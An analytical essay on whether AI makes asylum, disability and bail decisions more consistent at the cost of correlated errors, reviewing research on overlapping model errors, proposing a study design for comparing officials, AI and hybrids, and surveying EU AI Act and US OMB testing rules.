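With the summary, caseworkers no longer disagree, but they make almost as many mistakes. A second caseworker who read the transcript would catch nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes, while one who relied on the same summary would catch none. A quality reviewer who started from that summary would probably uphold the decision too. These errors are correlated, meaning they fall on the same cases each time because they have a single source.

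Caseworkers will disagree about the flawed files if only some of them rely on the summary. Those who check the transcript will usually find the second arrest that the others miss, so the result will depend on how careful the caseworker is. Risk scores create the same problem when some judges follow them and others ignore them, though here the disagreement at least gives a reviewer a chance to notice the omission.

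People sometimes catch a system's mistakes. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had made a tool show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff decisions moved closer to the tool's scores after it was introduced, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about the family, which could make a wrong score look suspicious.

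An omission from a summary is harder to spot, because what remains can be accurate and make sense. The summaries in the Home Office pilot had no references showing where in the transcript each point came from, which made checking slower. The designers left these out to keep the pilot technically simple, and some caseworkers said their absence reduced the time saved.

The applicant would be more likely to notice that an arrest was missing, but only if someone showed them the summary. According to EIN, an immigration-law information service, a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that parts of the Home Office's use of AI in asylum decisions are probably unlawful, particularly where applicants don't know AI is being used.

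## When is a consistent system worse than an inconsistent one?

Suppose an AI system wrongly refuses 200 of 1,000 valid claims, and all 200 applicants appeal. If the appeals go to a decision-maker who is equally accurate but makes unrelated mistakes, a fifth of those applicants lose again, so 40 valid claims fail for good. If the same system decides the appeals, or another system with the same errors, all 200 fail.

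Real appeals usually fall somewhere between the two. If both decision-makers have an error rate of p, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

share of valid claims refused twice = p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p at 20% and r at 0.5, 12% of valid claims fail twice.

This counts only valid claims. Suppose each decision-maker also wrongly grants 20% of invalid claims. People with invalid claims can appeal too, and an independent second decision gives them another chance of being wrongly granted, so 36% of them succeed instead of 20%. If half of all claims are valid, the total number of errors is the same with either kind of appeal. The independent appeal is then better only if a wrongful refusal is worse than a wrongful grant. That is a reasonable view in asylum cases, because a wrongful refusal can send someone back to persecution.

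Inconsistency helps people who need only one favorable decision, but it does more harm than consistency when a single bad decision is enough to ruin someone. Suppose an agency reviews each disability award three times, each review wrongly stops 20% of valid awards, and a stopped award never restarts. If the errors are unrelated, 49% of the people who deserve the benefit lose it. If every review makes the same errors, 20% do.

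### One algorithm, many refusals

In 2022 the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made a similar argument about whole markets. A good applicant rejected by one employer's algorithm can apply elsewhere, but that doesn't help if every employer uses the same algorithm. They argue that this repeated exclusion is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes shared algorithms as bottlenecks that can keep the same people from many opportunities in life. It reports that eight of the ten largest US federal agencies use the same service to screen résumés.

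In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the number of algorithms. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, and sharing changes only which ten. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the result differs if everyone above a fixed score succeeds, because a person then has a better chance of passing somewhere when the algorithms differ.

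Asylum and disability benefits fit this exception, since granting one valid claim does not use up a place that another applicant needs. Errors are also more serious here than in hiring. Creel and Hellman think a private employer who rejects someone for a poor reason does not normally wrong that person unless the exclusion is widespread. A public agency, however, owes every applicant the decision the law requires, and there is usually no other agency to try.

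*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse overall when firms compete for the same candidates. Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, one of whom is unsuitable. An algorithm ranks the unsuitable applicant first 5% of the time, second 25% of the time and last otherwise. If both firms use it, they hire its top two, so they hire the unsuitable applicant 30% of the time. If each firm has its own equally accurate algorithm with unrelated errors, the figure is about 22%, because the second firm ranks the remaining applicants independently. A shared algorithm could therefore be slightly more accurate than the private ones and still produce more bad hires. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that firms may rationally choose it anyway. The result applies less directly to courts, which do not compete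 for applicants.

### How much do AI systems' errors overlap?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures repeated exclusion by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the errors were independent. In the appeal example, that is 20% divided by 4%, or 5. A ratio of 1 means no more overlap than chance. The maximum possible ratio rises as systems become more accurate. For example, two systems that each fail the same 5% of people have a ratio of 20. A high ratio can therefore describe a small number of people, so the share of people whom every system fails matters too.

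In experiments with credit and census records, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same records generally had more overlap in whom they failed than models trained on separate samples. Building on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, and sometimes reduced the overlap. In the census data, the overlap was close to what chance would predict when measured by racial group, but higher when measured by individual. An agency that checked its systems only for differences between groups could miss people whom every system fails.

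Commercial products also fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three companies' products on each of eleven datasets from 2020 to 2022. On one speech dataset, the products got 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings wrong. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent. When a product improved, only about 10% of its gains were on cases that both rivals had failed, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier mistakes.

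Language models from different companies share mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 33%. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. The paper also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. If all the employers had used the same model, 75% would have had none. Some of these exclusions were probably correct, because the applicants were unsuitable for the job.

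More recent models' errors overlapped substantially on a test of legal knowledge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, though this figure is too high if it includes questions that only one model missed. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been unrelated, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so an appeal to a different model could correct many mistakes, though nobody would know in advance which model to ask.

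Models' errors overlap partly because almost any model would be likely to choose certain wrong answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this when they compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. On their scale, where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models that wrote most alike averaged 0.167 and pairs that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. An agency might therefore reduce shared errors by choosing models that write differently, but it would not eliminate them.

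Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often they all fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a leading group were wrong on 16 of 480 questions. That was far more than expected from how often pairs of models were wrong together, and the gap remained when the group had only one model from each company.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an example closer to a benefits decision. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged a hypothetical veteran ineligible in all three runs, although an exemption applied. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right every time. An agency that used one Claude model for the first decision and the other for the appeal would have refused the veteran twice, and running each model several times would not have helped. *Confidently Wrong* promotes a rule-based alternative to language models, and several of its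 results changed within six weeks, so it is better evidence that shared errors can happen than of how common they are.

### The case for uniform errors

Human errors also overlap, so appealing to a second judge may not get close to the 4% in the opening example. Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two AI models on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsies as the correct answer. The dermatologists' results overlapped more than the models' did. However, the models' overlap was greatest for patients with the darkest skin, while the dermatologists' did not vary significantly with skin tone. Replacing people with AI may therefore change who suffers repeated errors, even if it does not increase the number of those errors.

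Uniform errors are also easier to correct once someone finds them. Hedden and Raghavan note that discrimination may be easier to detect when results depend directly on one algorithm. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 200 disability claims because it misreads one kind of medical report. One successful complaint could lead the agency to the other 199, and one fix would protect future claimants. If the 200 refusals came from many judges who each misjudged different evidence, the agency would have to reread every file.

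But somebody has to notice the error before it can be corrected. When two officials disagree about a case, at least one of them may realise that something is wrong, whereas a system that repeats the same mistake gives no such warning. Even then, the error may persist. The 100-to-1 ratio for crack cocaine was written into federal law, and it still lasted more than two decades.

Nobody chose the lottery between judges as a safeguard. Asylum law protects people who meet its definition of a refugee, rather than just giving them a chance of protection. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something they cannot share, fairness requires giving them equal chances. That is a good argument for drawing lots for the last place in a lifeboat, but a poor one for refusing valid asylum claims at random, because all of them can be granted.

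An agency could instead combine the results of several systems and use the combined result in every case. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of hiring, an algorithm that averaged many firms' independent estimates chose better candidates than separate algorithms did. This approach treats applicants alike without relying on a single system. It works less well when the systems make the same mistakes, as the vote on Colombian law illustrates.

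### Is some variation worth keeping?

Mercy is a common reason for leaving decisions to people. A judge may spare an offender prison because of something no rule-maker foresaw, the kind of departure Posner and Saran defend. But if every judge would do the same in that case, their decisions are consistent. The benefit comes from letting judges respond to unexpected facts, and disagreement among them is a drawback of allowing it.

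Local knowledge can justify different results in cases that look alike on paper. A disability judge may know that a claimant's medical file is thin because the nearest specialist is hours away, not because the claimant is healthy. But local knowledge can also cause errors. The test in American disability law is whether suitable work exists in the national economy, so a judge who grants a claim only because there are few jobs nearby has applied the wrong test. If distance from a specialist matters, an agency could record it and have every decision-maker consider it.

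Disagreement can help the law develop, because a higher court can compare the reasoning of lower courts that reached different conclusions. It can also produce information that a uniform system would never collect. Hedden and Raghavan model people who repeatedly choose whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the better option does badly at first by chance, people who share records may abandon it and never learn that it was better. Groups that keep separate records are less likely to all make this mistake.

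Bail has the same problem, because nobody learns how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Lenient judges provide some of that information by releasing people whom stricter judges would jail. A court could learn more by gathering it deliberately, for example by releasing a small random sample of borderline defendants, though this would mean intentionally treating similar defendants differently. Many disagreements have no such value, as when two immigration judges differ over whether an applicant is lying, which does not clarify the law for anyone else.

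### Who controls a single system?

Variation between judges also makes it harder for one person to decide every case. Legomsky accepted some unequal asylum decisions to keep judges independent, and that independence would be more valuable if a single AI system decided the cases. The recent changes to the US immigration courts took many months, attracted press coverage and depended on individual judges going along with them. An official in charge of an AI system could affect every new case the same day by raising the score needed for a grant or rewriting one sentence of the system's instructions.

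Such control can have legitimate uses. An elected government may change asylum policy within the law, and a published threshold is easier to challenge in court than a hint that lenient judges will lose their jobs. A single change could also make every decision more generous. The danger is greatest when the setting is secret, or when the same officials control both the first decision and the appeal. The company that supplies the model also has power, because its updates can change results without a vote by legislators or judges.

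### What do the public and the courts want?

Surveys suggest that people accept AI as an assistant much more readily than as a judge. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) compiles many of them. In one, 70% of the public favored AI in supporting roles, but only 2% had high trust in it for key decisions. Only 9% of US judges thought courts should use language models, while most were unsure (Zhang and Xu give both 58% and 68%). In an experiment, 1,800 participants significantly preferred judges who relied only on their own expertise.

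Zhang and Xu argue that consistency itself is part of the problem, because judges see it as a threat to their independence and the public distrusts mechanical justice. The survey figures do not establish this. People may distrust AI because they expect it to make mistakes or discriminate, or because they want a person to hear their story. Someone could hold any of these views and still want judges to agree with one another more often.

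People may also underestimate how inconsistent judges are, as the insurance executives in Kahneman and colleagues' study did with their own underwriters. Someone who assumes that judges nearly always agree will see little to gain from a more consistent machine. A better survey would first tell people how often judges disagree. It could then ask whether they would rather face a judge or a machine with a stated error rate, and whether their answer would change if a person heard the appeal.

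## How should human, AI and hybrid decisions be compared?

Earlier studies each measured part of what an agency would need to know. In the 1982 disability review, officials decided the same files a second time, but without AI. The Dane County trial randomly varied whether a commissioner saw a risk score, but only one commissioner decided each case. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave language models the same appeals 20 times, but did not test judges in the same way. A researcher could combine these methods by having officials alone, officials with AI and the AI alone decide the same set of cases repeatedly, then counting how often the result changes within each process.

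### Choosing cases and people

The study should use real closed cases, drawn at random from the agency's records, with the outcomes removed. A random sample may contain few hard cases, so the researcher can deliberately include more of them, such as disability claims that depend on the last two of the five questions. The researcher then needs to weight the findings by each group's share of the caseload. Suppose hard cases make up a fifth of the caseload but half of the sample, and officials disagree on 40% of hard cases and 10% of the rest. The sample average is 25%, but the right figure for the agency is 16%.

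The AI and the officials should all get the same file. If the original decision-maker heard the applicant, the file should include a recording, because judges in the 1982 review allowed far fewer claims when the file left out the testimony. If the AI can read only text, another group of officials could decide from the transcript alone. Comparing their decisions with those of officials who saw the recording would show how much difference the missing information makes.

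*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving AI and people the same instructions, response format and tools when comparing them. The human baseline here should be trained officials, because the AI would assist or replace them, rather than the representative sample of adults that the paper suggests for comparing AI with people in general.

Many human baselines are poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that evaluations often used small or convenience samples, tested people and models on different questions, and did not report uncertainty. An agency can avoid a convenience sample by choosing officials at random from its staff list instead of asking for volunteers, who may be unusually careful or unusually keen on AI.

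*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, lists what readers need to know about a human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. The list applies equally well to human baselines made up of judges or examiners.

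### Setting up the comparison

The study needs at least four groups of decisions, or arms:

| Arm | Who decides | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | Two or more officials per file, independently | Measures the human baseline |
| Officials with AI | Two or more officials per file, each with the AI's output | Measures the hybrid process |
| AI alone | The AI, many times per file | Measures the AI's own inconsistency and error |
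| Officials with a cheaper reform | Two or more officials per file, with a checklist, for example | Tests whether the agency needs AI at all |

The study should randomly assign files to officials and to arms. If each official decides some files alone and others with AI, differences in officials' leniency cancel out between the arms. But officials may apply what they learn from the AI's output to later cases they decide alone. They may also get better or more tired as the study goes on. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which concerns AI agents in technical work, recommends random assignment or counterbalancing to deal with learning. Counterbalancing here would mean that half of the officials start alone and half start with AI. If the agency has enough officials, it is safer to keep each one in a single arm.

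To measure occasion noise, the researcher can give some officials a few of the same files again after two months, with the names and other minor details changed. Some officials will recognise a file, so the researcher should ask them afterwards which files they recognised and report the results with and without those files.

The AI should decide each file more times than the officials do, because its answers can vary for more reasons and extra runs cost little. Several staff members could each write instructions for it independently. With five sets of instructions, two versions of the model and ten runs of each combination, the AI would decide every file 100 times. The study should report separately how often the result changes between identical runs, between sets of instructions, and between model versions.

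The agency also has to decide in advance what to do if most officials would grant a claim it has already refused. Reopening the case seems the obvious answer, though the study could then have legal consequences.

### Separating the kinds of noise

Because several officials decide each file, the researcher can count disagreements directly instead of inferring a range from grant rates.

A statistical model can then divide the variation into its sources:

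decision = overall average + case + decision-maker + case × decision-maker + occasion

After the average and the strength of the case, the terms stand for level noise, stable pattern noise and occasion noise, in that order.

Suppose two officials in an agency disagree on 25% of files, and an official who sees the same file twice gives different answers 10% of the time. With grants counted as 1 and refusals as 0, squared noise is half the disagreement rate, or 0.125. Occasion noise is half of 10%, or 0.05, which is 40% of the total. If the officials' true grant rates on the same files have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, level noise is 0.15², or 0.0225 (18%). The remaining 0.0525 (42%) is stable pattern noise.

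The breakdown helps an agency choose a remedy. Telling officials how their grant rates compare could reduce level noise, but would do little about the other 82%. Reviewing each file a second time could reduce occasion noise. To reduce stable pattern noise, officials would need to agree on how to weigh the facts, which a guideline or a shared AI recommendation might help them do.

### How many cases?

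Suppose officials alone disagree on 25% of files and the agency hopes AI will reduce this to 18%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The number of cases needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

where p1 and p2 are the two disagreement rates. Here that is 7.85 × 0.335 / 0.0049, or about 537. Each case needs two decisions, so two arms require some 2,150 decisions. With only 100 cases per arm, the study would miss the improvement more than three-quarters of the time.

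The formula assumes that each case provides separate information. If the same two officials decide 20 cases together, an unusually mismatched pair affects all 20. The required number then rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of cases per pair and ρ is the correlation between disagreements in the same pair's cases. With 20 cases per pair and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, and the study needs about 4,200 decisions. Using many officials for a few cases each is therefore better than using a few officials for many.

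Using the same cases in both arms reduces the number of decisions needed, because officials with AI will often disagree about the same claims as officials working alone. If the correlation between disagreement in the two arms is 0.2, about 430 cases are enough. Each needs four decisions, so the total falls from 2,150 to about 1,720, before any allowance for clustering.

A study of a court that refuses nearly everyone would need more cases. At the immigration courts' June 2026 grant rate, judges can disagree on at most about 10% of cases. Detecting a proportionally similar fall in disagreement, from 10% to 7.2%, would take about 1,570 cases per arm.

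### What to report together

Refusing everyone would eliminate inconsistency, but it would also deny every valid claim. The table compares three processes for 1,000 asylum claims, 400 of which are valid. It assumes that every claim has one right result and that every refused applicant appeals once, to the same kind of process. It also assumes that officials refuse 20% of valid claims and grant 12% of invalid ones, with or without AI, and that their errors are uncorrelated when they work alone but have a correlation of 0.3 when they share the AI's advice.

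| | Officials alone | Officials with AI | Refuse everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | 25% | 18% | 0% |
| Grant rate | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| Wrong first decisions | 15% | 15% | 40% |
| Valid claims refused twice | 4% | 9% | 100% |
| Invalid claims granted in the end | 23% | 19% | 0% |

Judged by the first row alone, refusing everyone would rank first and officials alone last. With the AI, disagreement falls by exactly as much as the agency wanted, but officials make as many mistakes as before. More than twice as many people with valid claims now lose both times, while fewer people with invalid claims win. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the agency weighs refusing valid claims against granting invalid ones.

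The study should therefore report inconsistency alongside the grant rate, the error rate, the overlap of errors and the results after appeal. It should set the standard for what counts as an error before anyone sees the results. For asylum, the best available standard may be the decisions of a panel of specialists who have more time than an ordinary judge and do not know how the others decided. A second panel could decide some of the same files, because its agreement with the first panel is the most that can be expected of any process.

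Error rates for each nationality, language or sex matter too, but estimating them takes a larger sample than estimating the overall rate. In a sample of 537 cases, a group that makes up a tenth of applicants has about 54. If its error rate is 15%, the margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way. To find out whether AI treats a small group worse, researchers have to include extra cases from that group.

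Decisions need to be checked even when the reasons given for them are well written. In the European Court of Human Rights study, Raina and colleagues found almost no relationship between how comprehensive the law students considered GPT-5.4's reasoning and whether the model predicted the ruling correctly (a correlation of 0.08 across 60 answers). Reviewers who judge an AI system by its explanations could therefore easily approve wrong decisions.

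### When later events can be observed

For bail, and partly for sentencing, a study can check decisions against what people later did. Ben-Michael and colleagues designed a method for this situation, in which the agency randomly chooses the cases where an official sees the AI's advice. The agency can do this even where the law requires a person to decide. The person affected must not know whether the official saw the advice, since knowing might change their behaviour. Advice in one case must also not affect the official's decision in the next, so Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests in their Dane County data.

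The method compares officials with and without AI, and also gives a range for how well the AI would do alone. If the official and the AI agree, they are both right or both wrong. If they disagree and the official released the person without cash bail, the records show what happened. The only unknown cases are those where the official demanded cash and the AI would not have. In the Dane County group without the printout, there were 89 of these among 943 cases. The AI would have been right in all of these cases if all 89 people would have behaved well, and the official would have been right in all of them if none would have. Results from the group with the printout narrow this range. The agency can test a new AI system without another trial by running it on every case in the same records.

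The method also requires the agency to state how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose AI advice leads to 20 fewer missed court dates per 1,000 people but 50 more needless demands for cash. The advice is worthwhile only if a missed court date is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless demand. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest testing which relative weights would rule out one process or the other, so that readers with different priorities can draw their own conclusions.

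One limitation of this method is that it defines a correct decision by how someone would behave without cash bail. If someone would miss court with or without bail, requiring them to pay counts as correct, even though the payment achieves nothing. The method also cannot measure error in asylum cases, which have no comparable outcome.

### Unfair comparisons

Comparisons can be unfair to people or to AI:

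| Comparison | Unfair to | Fairer version |
|---|---|---|
| The best of many models against an average official | Officials | Choose the model on one set of cases and test it on another |
| An ordinary model against the best official | AI | Use officials drawn at random |
| AI that reads a judge's own account of the facts against officials who read the evidence | Officials | Give both the evidence |
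| AI that reads a summary against judges who hear witnesses | Usually AI | Give both the same file, and measure the effect of testimony separately |
| AI that repeats each case against officials who decide it once | AI | Have officials repeat some cases |
| AI whose output staff correct before anyone sees it against unaided officials | Officials | Count the staff time and give officials the same amount |

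When a tester picks the best of many models, its lead can be due to luck. Suppose 15 models would each agree with a specialist panel on 80% of cases in the long run, and a tester tries them on 100 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the highest score will be about 87% on average. On a new set of cases, the winner would average 80%.

The opposite mistake is to require AI to beat the best person available. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgment in designing research experiments, had at least two experts attempt each task and used the better attempt as the human baseline. This is a reasonable way to test whether AI can outperform leading researchers. But an asylum applicant gets whichever judge the court assigns, so the right comparison is a typical judge, even if the best judge is the right model for training.

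A summary can also make the AI's task easier if a judge wrote it to fit the result, because the AI does not have to find the facts in a long interview. A study based on published judgments has the same problem, and the model may have seen those judgments in training. Using recent, unpublished files avoids both problems.

Old results can make a comparison unfair to either AI or human officials. Much of the research on AI in legal cases used models from 2024 or 2025, and much of the research on disability judges is over 40 years old. An agency choosing between today's model and today's officials needs new measurements of both.

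### Compared with what?

Even if AI makes decisions more consistent, a cheaper reform might do the same. In the large pool of judges imagined earlier, two judges who each decide alone disagree on 19.6% of cases. If panels of three judges voting independently decided instead, two panels would disagree on 15.6%.

The agency can get the same improvement with about 2.2 decisions per case instead of three by having two judges decide each case and calling in a third only if they disagree. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the 20% of cases in which the pool of judges splits evenly, where even a much larger panel would be as likely to grant as to refuse. A guideline that settled the disputed question could help in those cases if the judges agreed on the facts.

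Panels may correct fewer mistakes when their members discuss the case first, because members tend to conform, as they did in São Paulo. A checklist, which costs almost nothing to try, could ask each official to answer the same questions about an applicant's credibility, in the same order, before reaching a decision. Kahneman and colleagues recommend judging the parts of a problem separately in this way before forming an overall view. The disappointing results of reviewing draft opinions at the Board of Veterans' Appeals are a reason to test such reforms rather than assume they work.

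*Between Spark and Silicon* warns against weakening the comparison group to make a new system look better. If officials already use a good search tool, the group working without AI should keep it. Researchers should also test the AI's features separately, because a summary, a list of relevant evidence and a recommendation may have different effects. An agency might want the summary and the list without the recommendation.

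The arms of the study should cost about the same, or the study should report the difference. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that equal time does not mean equal resources, and that human review is not free. If an AI tool costs as much per case as 20 minutes of an official's time, one arm could instead give officials 20 extra minutes to reread the file or discuss it with a colleague. Another arm could use AI only to send a case to a second official when the AI's answer differs from the first official's. That arm should be compared with one in which the same number of cases, chosen at random, get a second reading.

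### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on "high-risk" uses of AI, including uses in all three fields compared here. The requirements cover AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications, decides who is eligible for essential public benefits, or helps judges research and apply the law. The European Commission gives software that drafts judgments as an example of the last. In its guidance on migration, the Commission also says that accuracy is particularly important in asylum because applicants are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions.

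The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to test a high-risk system before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds they set in advance, and to ensure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. *Article 15*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the developer must declare in the instructions for use.

Neither article requires a comparison with human officials. A developer could declare that its system agrees with past decisions 85% of the time without measuring how often two officials agree with each other. The word "consistently" refers to the system's own performance, so a system could meet that requirement while making the officials who use it less consistent with one another.

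What counts as "appropriate" also remains unclear. The Act presumes that systems built to official technical standards meet its requirements, but most of those standards do not yet exist. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers how developers manage quality within their organisations.

The missing standards were one reason the European Union postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. The rules now apply to these three fields from 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The same amendments let developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough, which makes it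 easier to measure errors by group. Developers must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the text, the high-risk rules exempt AI that only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, if it does not pose a significant risk and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment. A tool that showed a court which judges had unusual grant rates might qualify, although the exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

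### Testing under US federal rules

American federal agencies have a duty that comes closer to requiring a human baseline. In an April 2025 memo, OMB, the White House budget office, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or access to services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if its output plays that role in asylum risk assessments, decisions about government benefits, or sentencing and bail determinations in law enforcement.

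Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results. It must also write an impact assessment that describes the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes". Someone in the agency who did not help to develop the system must review it. The agency must then monitor the system and give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had a year to comply, and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices.

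An agency can base the comparison with existing processes on "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so it can say that AI will make decisions more consistent without measuring how consistent they are now. An agency might also argue that a summary of an interview falls outside the definition because it is not a principal basis for the official's decision, even if the official reads nothing else. The memo applies to agencies, including the immigration courts, but not to the federal and state judges who sentence offenders.

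*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces these practices to a decade of work by campaigners, companies and academics, which led to a first memo under the Biden administration. The Trump administration replaced that memo but kept the idea of minimum practices, so the testing requirement has some support in both parties.

Agencies can still avoid it. Pilots of limited size and length are exempt, although a pilot is the easiest time to randomise who uses the AI and to have some cases decided twice. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must review each waiver every year, report it to OMB and, in most cases, publish a summary.

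The Department of Homeland Security, which employs the asylum officers, broadened its waiver powers in September 2026. Its chief AI officer can now waive any requirement in the department's own AI directive, including its bans on certain uses, according to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that such a waiver needs no independent review or public notice and never expires. But the directive requires waivers to be consistent with government-wide policy, so if the department exempts a high-impact asylum tool from OMB's minimum practices, OMB's rules on reviewing and publishing waivers should still apply.
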